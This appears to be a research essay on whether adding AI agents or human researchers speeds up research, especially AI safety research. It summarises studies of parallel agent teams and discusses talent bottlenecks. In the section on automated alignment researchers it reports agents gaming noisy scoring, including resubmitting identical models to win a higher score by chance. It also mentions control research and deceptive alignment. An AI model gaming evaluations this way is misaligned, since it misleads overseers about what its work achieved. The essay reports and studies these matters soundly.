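When $p$ is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success and a hundred give 99%. The first attempt adds 5 percentage points and the hundredth adds 0.03.

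The steep flattening of the curve does not by itself show a parallelization penalty, because a hundred attempts spread over ten years would also give a 99% chance of success. Working in sequence does save money, as with Nelson's prototypes, because the work can stop at the first success, which takes about 20 attempts on average. Running ten at a time takes about 25, so with agents that finish in hours, a planner can avoid most of the waste and still finish within a few days. The flattening disappears if each agent works on a different problem. Ten agents then solve half a problem on average, and a hundred solve five.

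Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because they tend to have the same blind spots. The table compares three sets of problems on which a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average.

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has $p$ = 5% | Half have $p$ = 10%, the rest are impossible | A tenth have $p$ = 50%, the rest are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 10% |
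| 100 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

In the last column, the first ten attempts solve nearly everything the model can solve, and the next ninety add almost nothing. Correlated failures like these strengthen the case for working in stages if someone can examine the early failures and try a different approach. If the model lacks the ability to solve the problem, working in stages doesn't help either.

### The best of a hundred agents

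Many research tasks have degrees of success. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested 12 such tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips, formalizing a mathematical proof and exploiting flaws in a web browser. On each task they ran about a hundred separate agents for 12 hours each. A program scored every solution, and only the best one counted. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about a hundred did.

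The reason is that when equally capable agents work independently, the hundredth has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating all the others. If their scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score of $N$ agents is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N, \qquad a_N \approx \sqrt{2\ln N} \text{ for large } N.$$

The exact value of $a_N$ is 1.54 for ten agents and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The formula predicts a best score of 70 for ten agents and 82 for a hundred. Wang and colleagues measured 69 for ten. In the formula's predictions, the first nine extra agents add about 18 points, and the next ninety add about 11.

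On average across the 12 tasks, each extra agent between the tenth and the twentieth raised the best score by 0.64%. Doubling the number of agents from ten to twenty therefore raised it by about 6%, which corresponds to a returns exponent of 0.09. This is well below the average of 0.2 in the meta-analysis of older research, but the two numbers aren't really comparable. The scores don't measure how much knowledge was produced, and some of them cannot go above 100. Keeping only the best solution also discards anything useful in the other ninety-nine solutions.

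Agents did better when they could share what they found. Wang and colleagues also ran teams of ten agents that posted notes on a common forum, with no manager. On 8 of the 12 tasks, one team scored higher on average than the best of ten separate agents. The best of ten teams scored 27% higher than the best of a hundred separate agents, averaged over all the tasks. On the proof, the best team scored 54.8 points and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Adding a second team, which doubled the number of agents from ten to twenty, raised the best score by about 13%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.17.

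On the four tasks where the researchers tried much larger teams, the score fell when a single team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. Teams in which one agent assigned the work scored lower than teams without a manager.

These results measure a parallelization penalty directly, because the model, task and hours stayed the same while the number of agents changed. The cause of the penalty is less certain. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that large groups of people or language models tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists redundant outputs, limited diversity and coordination costs as explanations other studies have given for similar declines. It adds that few studies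 have looked at the number of agents, coordination costs and performance together.

The penalty also comes from crowding a single task. A field with ten times as many researchers could work on ten times as many problems, if that many were worth working on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere claim in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, the exponent for the whole field could be much higher than 0.09 or 0.17 until those directions run out.

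### Side by side or in sequence

Wang and colleagues also compared parallel with sequential work on the machine-learning task, using two agents for 6 hours or one agent for 12. Doubling a lone agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while a team of two working for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than a lone agent working for 6.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found much the same on most of their tasks. They gave one agent a budget on each of four automatically scored tasks, then divided the same budget among four agents. They also tested a team of four that could see one another's solutions and restarted three times. At each restart, every agent lost its memory and files except the best solution so far. The table gives averages over three runs.

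| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Program for a simulated chip (cycles, fewer is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Second optimization problem (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents did better than the single agent on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. The single agent should have come out ahead if agents working at the same time simply got in one another's way. Its own history held it back, and it made smaller edits and reasoned less as its session grew longer. By the fourth dollar of spending on the programming contest, it was changing only a few lines at a time.

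A series of fresh agents, each starting from the last one's best solution, is therefore a fairer example of sequential work. When an agent stopped improving on the programming contest, Tan and colleagues found that letting it continue gained 1.6% for $6.66, while replacing it with a fresh agent gained 4.5% for $3.44. So the poor performance of one long session is a weakness of these agents, and provides little evidence about whether research in general is better done quickly.

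The same experiment gives a rough measure of returns within a period. After a restart, every agent made 30 proposals, whether it worked alone or alongside three others.

| Agents after the restart | Average cost | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | $3.44 | 40,000 |
| Four separate agents | $13.97 | 69,000 |
| Team of four | $15.32 | 88,000 |

Spending four times as much on separate agents raised progress by about 70%, which implies an exponent of 0.4. The team's results imply an exponent of about 0.5. But each estimate rests on three repetitions with widely varying results, and the groups of four started from better solutions, which are harder to improve. These estimates are compatible with Gan's assumed exponent of 0.5 but give it little support.

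How well a task divides can matter more than how many agents work on it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small groups in 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organizing the agents. Each group had the same maximum computing budget as a single agent, so each of its members could do less work.

Every kind of group beat the single agent by 57% to 81% on financial analysis, where agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of group did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, then used up its budget passing messages about steps that were hardly necessary. Across all six sets of tasks, groups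 did 0.3% worse on average than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues could not distinguish the overall effect of the number of agents from zero, but they never used more than four. Adding agents tended to make performance worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their strongest models, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, and groups of newer models might perform differently.

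Agents working separately did well in Wang and Tan's tests but badly in some of the others, partly because the experimenters combined the agents' work differently. Wang and Tan kept the highest-scoring solution, while Kim and colleagues joined the separate answers together without checking which was right.

Dividing a task also saves less time when the parts are unequal. *From Delegation to Coordination (2026)*, which studies a main agent that sends research questions to several others, points out that the group's speed depends on its slowest agent. If four agents need 10 steps each and a fifth needs 50, the group finishes in 50 steps, while one agent would take 90. Adding a sixth agent can't shorten the 50 steps unless it takes over part of the longest job. Work that must happen in order imposes the same limit, but here the main agent also may not know in advance which question will take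 longest.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Most of these experiments used programming or optimization tasks, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on safety research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving users, flattering them or complying with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the misbehavior in a small model without making that model much less capable.

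Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, submitted it for automatic scoring and posted the result to a forum that the other four could read. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures. The top-scoring method for each failure also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. These people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and spent up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the small model's original score and a perfect one on deception, while the people closed 20%.

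Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good, the top score would still be too high by more than two and a half standard deviations of the measurement noise. A few agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

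The agents cost far less per hour than a human researcher. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 in model use, excluding the chips for training, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. At that price it is affordable to run many agents at once, but the comparison doesn't show how much a tenth or hundredth agent would add.

The agents proposed similar methods. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power-seeking, 95% used the same general technique, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from. They measured variety by sorting the methods into eight families and calculating how evenly the agents used them. At first the variety was equivalent to using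 nearly four families equally, compared with fewer than three when all the agents started from the same idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, both groups had narrowed to the equivalent of 1.3 families.

The duplication may be less severe than it looks, because two methods in the same family can be very different, and an agent may be improving on another agent's work instead of repeating it. Across the ten failures, runs with more varied ideas did not score higher. Starting from five human ideas didn't improve the results either. The convergence is consistent with a parallelization penalty, but it doesn't show how much additional agents would have achieved.

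Removing the forum is a closer test of how much the agents lose when they cannot coordinate. In runs on flattery, five agents who couldn't see one another's results closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while five with the forum closed 23.3%. By these figures, isolation would reduce progress by about a quarter. But each figure comes from one run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs could differ by more than these two do.

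Progress also slowed within each run. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. In two runs that each lasted a week, twelve agents tried to fix ten kinds of failure at once in larger models. One run produced its best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

These runs had a fixed number of agents, so adding agents did not cause the slowdown. More likely, the agents had used up the easy improvements or were close to the limit of what the small models and short training runs allowed. Comparing the five-agent and twelve-agent runs does not isolate the effect of team size either, because the twelve-agent runs also used different models, more computing power and a different scoring system.

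### Work without an automatic score

A program can score a hundred training methods on a benchmark but can't check whether a new theory of deception is correct. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

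Two papers are too few for a general estimate, and the study was not designed to measure how results change with the number of agents. It suggests that success rates on scored tasks may not carry over to open-ended questions. If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of answering such a question, a hundred independent attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing an answer. The chance is lower still if the agents all lack the same ability.

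Someone also has to recognize the right answer. Suppose each attempt is right 5% of the time, and a reviewer accepts every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones. For every 100 attempts, the reviewer accepts about 5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones. The planner then picks one of these at random.

| Attempts | Chance of ending with a right answer, perfect reviewer | Chance with this reviewer |
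|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 34% |

Adding agents can't raise the last column above 34%, because it increases wrong answers in the same proportion as right ones. Improving the reviewer can raise this limit, to 84% if the reviewer accepted only 1% of wrong answers.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that alignment research involves many tasks where mistakes of this kind are hard to catch. The main risk it describes is that agents could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Agreement among a hundred agents would provide little reassurance if they all made the same mistake. The success function in the funder's problem would have to allow for this, since a larger stock of apparent knowledge could make a planner more confident without making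 AI safer.

The same benchmark can therefore help improve a model's behaviour but still be a poor guide to how adding agents would affect safety research as a whole. The agents in Anthropic's study worked on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. Finding failures that nobody has thought of and inventing tests for them are harder to do in parallel, at least until someone can say what counts as success.

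### From more code to more progress

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. There was no corresponding rise in downloads.

One would expect this pattern if the people who review, test and plan software could not keep up with the people and agents who write it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review (2026)*, a study of a company's "2x" mandate over time, identifies human review as a constraint. Kingman's formula implies that the wait for a busy reviewer can grow much faster than the number of submissions.

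Neither result measures a parallelization penalty among programmers. The extra code might consist of smaller or less useful changes, and a company could release the same number of products while improving each one more. If review is the constraint, more reviewers or better automatic checks would relieve it. Spreading the same coding over more years would help only if it let the company review more code in total, for example by using time its reviewers would otherwise have free later.

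The comparison with final results is even harder for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop between better AI and faster research by multiplying its elasticities. Each elasticity is the percentage change in one step when the step before it increases by 1%. Suppose 1% better AI provides 1% more effective research labour, 1% more labour produces 0.5% more research progress, and 1% more progress makes AI 1% better. The product is 0.5, so each improvement leads to one half as large, and the acceleration dies out.

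A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the actual loop is not yet strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, although it appears to be getting stronger. A returns exponent below 1 would help explain this, but so would a weak response anywhere else in the loop. They also consider that AI might get better at the measurable tasks in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, a laboratory's agents could solve more benchmark problems every month while contributing little more to safety research that no benchmark measures.

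## What is known about returns in safety research

Nobody appears to have measured a returns exponent for AI safety research as a whole. Estimates from other sciences describe older and larger fields, and Anthropic's automated researchers worked only on failures that people already knew how to score. The evidence from within the field is arguments about the nature of the work, rough counts of people and papers, and the impressions of those who hire, train and fund researchers.

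### Work that has to happen in order

Ord thought that research with many successive stages might need an early start. He compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. But he couldn't tell whether the benefit of starting early would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the idea with numbers in *A note about differential technological development*. He was responding to researchers who thought it worth speeding up AI a little if the same work advanced safety more. In his simplified example, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these can be split into separate five-year projects. The other 100 form four strands, each of which takes 25 years and can't be sped up. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward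 by two years leaves too little time to finish those strands, even if all 900 person-years of divisible work get done as a result.

Returns in this example are constant up to forty people and zero beyond that. Forty people can finish everything in 25 years, with four on the slow strands and 36 on the rest. Twenty people would take 50 years, so doubling the field from twenty to forty doubles its pace. Adding people beyond forty doesn't bring the finishing date forward, so no single exponent describes returns both below and above forty.

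The cheapest schedule also differs from those that a parallelization penalty produces. Four people must start now and work for 25 years, but the divisible work can wait until year 20, when 180 people each start a project. If savings earn 5%, waiting cuts the cost of that work by 63% in today's money. The risk of an early deadline is not a reason to start the divisible work sooner, because that work is useless without the slow strands, which nobody could finish in time anyway. Serial depth is therefore a reason to start a small programme early, but not to spread the whole budget over time. If the divisible work reduces risk by itself, as many people doing it presumably believe, a funder has a reason to pay for some of it sooner.

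Soares supports the long strands with examples from the history of science. He thinks that general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry needed someone to withdraw for years and rebuild the concepts. He also thinks that progress in a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation that isn't attached to the old ideas. He picked these famous breakthroughs to make a point, and the four strands and 25 years are illustrations rather than estimates.

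One reader objected that all his examples come from mathematics or theory, whereas engineering sped up in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that once someone works out an approach, an enormous number of engineers could probably work on it in parallel. A third suggested that a less rigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI systems near the current level, which could then help with the next ones. Few people would dispute that a deep theory of safety is slow to develop, and these readers disagree mainly about whether one is needed.

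Recent work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many other ways, fits the reply on a small scale. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 17 pieces of work on the effect from a single year. Once Jan Betley and colleagues had described it, other teams could study its causes, its remedies and its appearance in other models at the same time. Those teams had to wait months at most, rather than decades, for the first discovery.

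### More directions than people

The case for nearly constant returns starts with the field being small and varied. The review's *Methodology* page describes sorting a year of public work into about 70 research agendas. This fits Wen and colleagues' claim that alignment has more good research directions than people to work on them. The table gives Arb Research's estimates of full-time staff for a few agendas and the number of papers and posts listed for each.

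| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering: working out what computations a model performs | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding: splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control: getting useful work from AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers | 5–50 | 22 |
| Lie detectors for AI models | 10–50 | 11 |
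| Causal abstractions: checking whether a model follows a known algorithm | 10–30 | 3 |
| Hyperstition: how stories about AI affect the AI trained on them | 1–10 | 4 |

People working on lie detectors are unlikely to repeat the work of people studying stories about AI. Within an agenda, work overlaps more as the number of researchers grows. In the earlier model, where researchers choose at random among 100 approaches, adding 1% more researchers would increase the number of approaches tested by 0.86% in an agenda with 30 people and by 0.58% in one with 100. If equally good agendas exist, a funder could avoid these diminishing returns by doubling the field through new agendas of the same size.

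These counts aren't enough to estimate the exponent, however. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and warns that its figures are off by an unknown factor. Its range for control research implies from 0.4 to 4.4 pieces of work per person. The agendas also overlap, and one OpenAI paper on the internal features behind emergent misalignment appears in four places.

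Comparing years doesn't help either, because the review grew as a result of its compilers looking harder, as they say themselves. It had about 300 links in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while the field grows by around 20% a year, according to the *Methodology* page. Dividing one growth rate by the other would give an exponent of about 5, which would imply that doubling the field multiplied its output by 40.

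Sparse coding may be an example of crowding. The table lists more work on it than on any other agenda, but in the same year an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on the main technique and gave it a lower priority. If the technique turns out to be a dead end, a smaller first round of work might have been enough to show this. But dozens of parallel attempts may have exposed its limits sooner, and other researchers still consider it promising.

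Funders can add to the crowding. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* reports interviews from 2024 in which funders of independent researchers said they would rather see more proposals on a few established directions than many speculative new agendas. They may be right, but their preference steers newcomers toward the same few directions even when many others are unexplored. This makes the exponent for the next million dollars lower than one would expect from the number of possible agendas.

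### Two teams with one result

If duplication were common, independent teams would often arrive at the same result. Arb Research lists a possible case from 2025. Daniel Tan and colleagues published a paper on "inoculation prompting", which means asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, and so did Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The shared name suggests that at least one team knew about the other before publishing, so this isn't clear evidence of accidental duplication. Published cases are also a poor guide to how often duplication happens, because a team that learns it has been beaten to a result may change or abandon its project, and nobody counts the wasted work.

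Some repetition is worthwhile. Connor Kissane and colleagues replicated an Anthropic tool for comparing two versions of a model and released their version as open source, so people outside the company could work with it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, learn different features when researchers train them twice on the same data, so a researcher who trained only one could easily mistake its features for the model's own.

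Suppose that 30% of proposed safety methods work, and that a team testing a method approves it 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If one team approves a method, there is a 63% chance that it works, and if two teams approve it independently, the chance rises to 87%.

The second team could wait for the first team's results and test only the methods that pass. This takes an average of 1.38 tests per method. If both teams start together, they run two tests per method, or 45% more, but if each test takes six months, they save six months on every method that passes. At an arrival hazard of 10% a year, there is nearly a 5% chance that the deadline falls during those six months. The extra testing could easily be worthwhile for a method that a laboratory is about to rely on, but probably not for a routine experiment.

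All this assumes the teams make different mistakes. If both use the same flawed benchmark, the second approval adds nothing and the chance stays at 63%. Teams that work at the same time without talking have some advantage here, because neither can copy the other's errors.

### Who can supervise the newcomers

MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but organisations couldn't absorb them. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of them before quality falls, so organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision. If that is right, doubling the field's budget next year would produce much less than twice the research.

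We can't tell from the interviews how much less. MATS chose the organisations, summarised its impressions, and didn't estimate how many juniors a mentor can handle or how fast quality falls. It also found that some larger organisations had room to grow but couldn't get approval to hire, which is a bureaucratic limit rather than a research one.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. If mentors were the only constraint, the programmes would be full. The empty places suggest that organisers expect the next applicant to be noticeably weaker, so the quality of recruits may fall even when mentors are available. The fellowship figures come from the author's own unpublished research.

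The most direct statement about returns comes from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that bring people into AI safety. They wrote in spring 2026 that the field was getting "smaller returns from additional researchers", especially those outside the top 10%. In their experience, research job adverts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for programme managers, operations staff and other generalists often attract zero to five. They based this on two years of running programmes and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

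Kairos and Constellation were also announcing a new programme to train generalists, so they had an interest in the conclusion. If the next recruit adds less than the last, researchers may be duplicating one another's work, the best people may have already joined, or the easiest problems may be gone. Only duplication is strictly a parallelization penalty, and a slower schedule wouldn't necessarily help with the other two.

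These three accounts aren't three separate confirmations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on material from MATS and on posts by grantmakers at one foundation, as its author acknowledges.

Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, in a field they say has a few thousand researchers. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier graduates went on to work in AI safety. If every programme did as well, at least 1,600 people would join in a year, far more than 20% growth allows. One likely reason is that a typical newcomer goes through several programmes in turn and is counted more than once. Another is that many graduates don't find jobs. A shortage of supervisors would cause that, but so would anything else that limits the number of jobs.

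Grantmaking may be an even narrower bottleneck. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 30 and 60 people worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and they often leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time to assess them. If the total is $300 million, each person distributes an average of $5 million to $10 million a year.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* models such limits simply, by treating effective research effort as the smaller of two quantities, the raw inputs and the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and integrate the work. Mentors, managers and grantmakers fit the second description well. If a field has 1,000 researchers but can coordinate only 800, adding 200 researchers does not raise output, but adding the capacity to coordinate 200 more raises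 it by 25%.

That capacity can grow. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving, probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, tripled its technical safety team. Nobody has reported whether their grants were as good afterwards. Most of these accounts describe the difficulty of growing quickly. They contain almost no evidence about how productive a large field would be once it had enough supervisors. They are therefore a reason to train mentors and grantmakers early, but not to assume that the exponent will stay low permanently.

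### Formulating the question

David Demitri Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is deciding what to investigate. He distinguishes between carrying out a specified experiment, turning a vague worry into a precise question, and judging which directions matter. One example of a vague worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Researchers would have to define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing.

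In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but to make formulating questions only about twice as fast over the next 18 months. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on each. If the technical work becomes ten times as fast and formulating questions takes as long as before, the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. If formulating questions also becomes twice as fast, they finish 3.3 times as many. Even if the technical work then took no time at all, they would finish only 4 times as many.

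Africa's evidence is informal. Three of the five research agendas he considers had explicitly not found the right precise questions. Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth, had gone slowly despite a very strong team and access to automation. He calls the quantitative evidence on formulating questions thin. He also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the views that capable people to execute projects are a key bottleneck and that a lack of taste in choosing projects is the main one. Africa's own team specialises in strategic judgment, which he thinks AI will automate last.

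His figures show AI's technical skill rising fast. When he wrote, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from about 10% a few months before. This fits his view that machines are rapidly taking over technical work, but it is also a reason not to assume that formulating questions will stay difficult for them.

If Africa is right, funding more people to run experiments has sharply diminishing returns, because they will run short of good questions. Twice as many people formulating questions, on different agendas, might still produce twice as many good ones. But funding can't quickly increase the number of people who can do this, so his argument is more about talent and training than about parallel work.

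Others disagree with him about what is scarce. Kairos and Constellation believe there are already more good technical and policy ideas than people able to carry them out. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed currently prefer to hire people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, though most of the technical ones expect people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years. Africa, Kairos and Constellation each emphasise the kind of work they do or train people for. MATS has less to gain from its main finding, since a shortage of supervisors makes it harder to place the people it trains.

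### Different kinds of work

These disagreements are harder to settle because they concern more than one kind of research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up. Areas score higher if they have shorter tasks, more routine engineering, clearer feedback or less dependence on compute.

| Area | Short tasks | Routine engineering | Clear feedback | Little need for compute |
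|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Interpretability | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Control | 6.3 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Alignment theory | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

The ratings combine the author's judgment with answers from three AI models, after about a week's work. The author deliberately did not rate how easily work in each area can be divided among people, but the ratings bear on this indirectly. Short tasks are easier to divide than long ones, if each doesn't depend on the one before. Theory comes last on every measure except compute, which fits Soares's view that it needs a few people working for a long time. The feedback scores are low in every area, so adding researchers to any of them may produce wrong answers that are hard to weed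 out.

The table below compares five kinds of work. The evidence column lists counts, ratings and reported impressions, none of which measures an exponent. The last two columns are inferences from that evidence.

| Kind of work | Likely source of a penalty | Evidence | Better-fitting assumption | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make models misbehave) | Tests that overlap | Many separate papers in one year; high ratings for short tasks and routine engineering | Nearly constant returns, as long as the tests differ | A small permanent team, with bursts of work when important models appear |
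| Interpretability experiments | Too many teams using one technique before anyone knows whether it works | 44 pieces of work on sparse coding, and a leading team's retreat from it | Diminishing returns within a technique, milder across techniques | Rounds of a few months, with results shared after each |
| Theory | Steps that depend on earlier ones; few people able to do the work | Soares's historical examples; lowest rating for short tasks | Steeply diminishing returns within one programme, nearly constant across unrelated ones | Start now and keep small teams going for years |
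| Policy work | Contacts and experience that take years to build | A few interviews and very little public data | Costs of growing quickly | Build capacity early and keep money for times when laws are likely to change |
| Field-building | Too few mentors, managers and grantmakers | Interviews and hiring experience, often from organisations with a stake in the answer | Costs of growing quickly | Start early and expand gradually |

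Evaluations fit the constant-returns assumption best because one team can test a model for hacking skills while another tests whether it can detect that it is being watched. The website version of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts 34 papers on capability tests, 13 on autonomy, 11 on self-awareness and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. Timing also matters more for evaluations, because a test of today's models may show little about those of 2030. A funder who expects AI to arrive later therefore has a good reason to save some money for testing later models.

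Interpretability experiments can also often run in parallel. Africa reports that Anthropic favours running ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a large model. But the experiments share methods, so a discovery about a method can change which experiments are worth doing. Researchers can deal with this by pausing every few months to compare results, so they don't need to spread the work over decades.

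For theory, whether to assume constant or diminishing returns depends on whether the funder is considering one programme or several. Adding ten people to one programme may do little to speed it up, but funding ten unrelated programmes at once could still have nearly constant returns if ten good theorists with different ideas are available.

Field-building has the strongest case for an early start. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because the people it attracts recruit others. He also warned that growing as fast as possible might change the movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. Together, these points favour starting well before the field needs the people and increasing the effort steadily, although they don't establish what rate of growth would be too fast.

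The policy row is the least certain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no current public information on what policy organisations need, and MATS Research interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. Some policy jobs require a particular citizenship or a home in Washington or Brussels, which makes the field harder to expand quickly. A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even advocates often disagree about which of their actions helped. If so, researchers might be unable to estimate the exponent even after a year with twice as many advocates.
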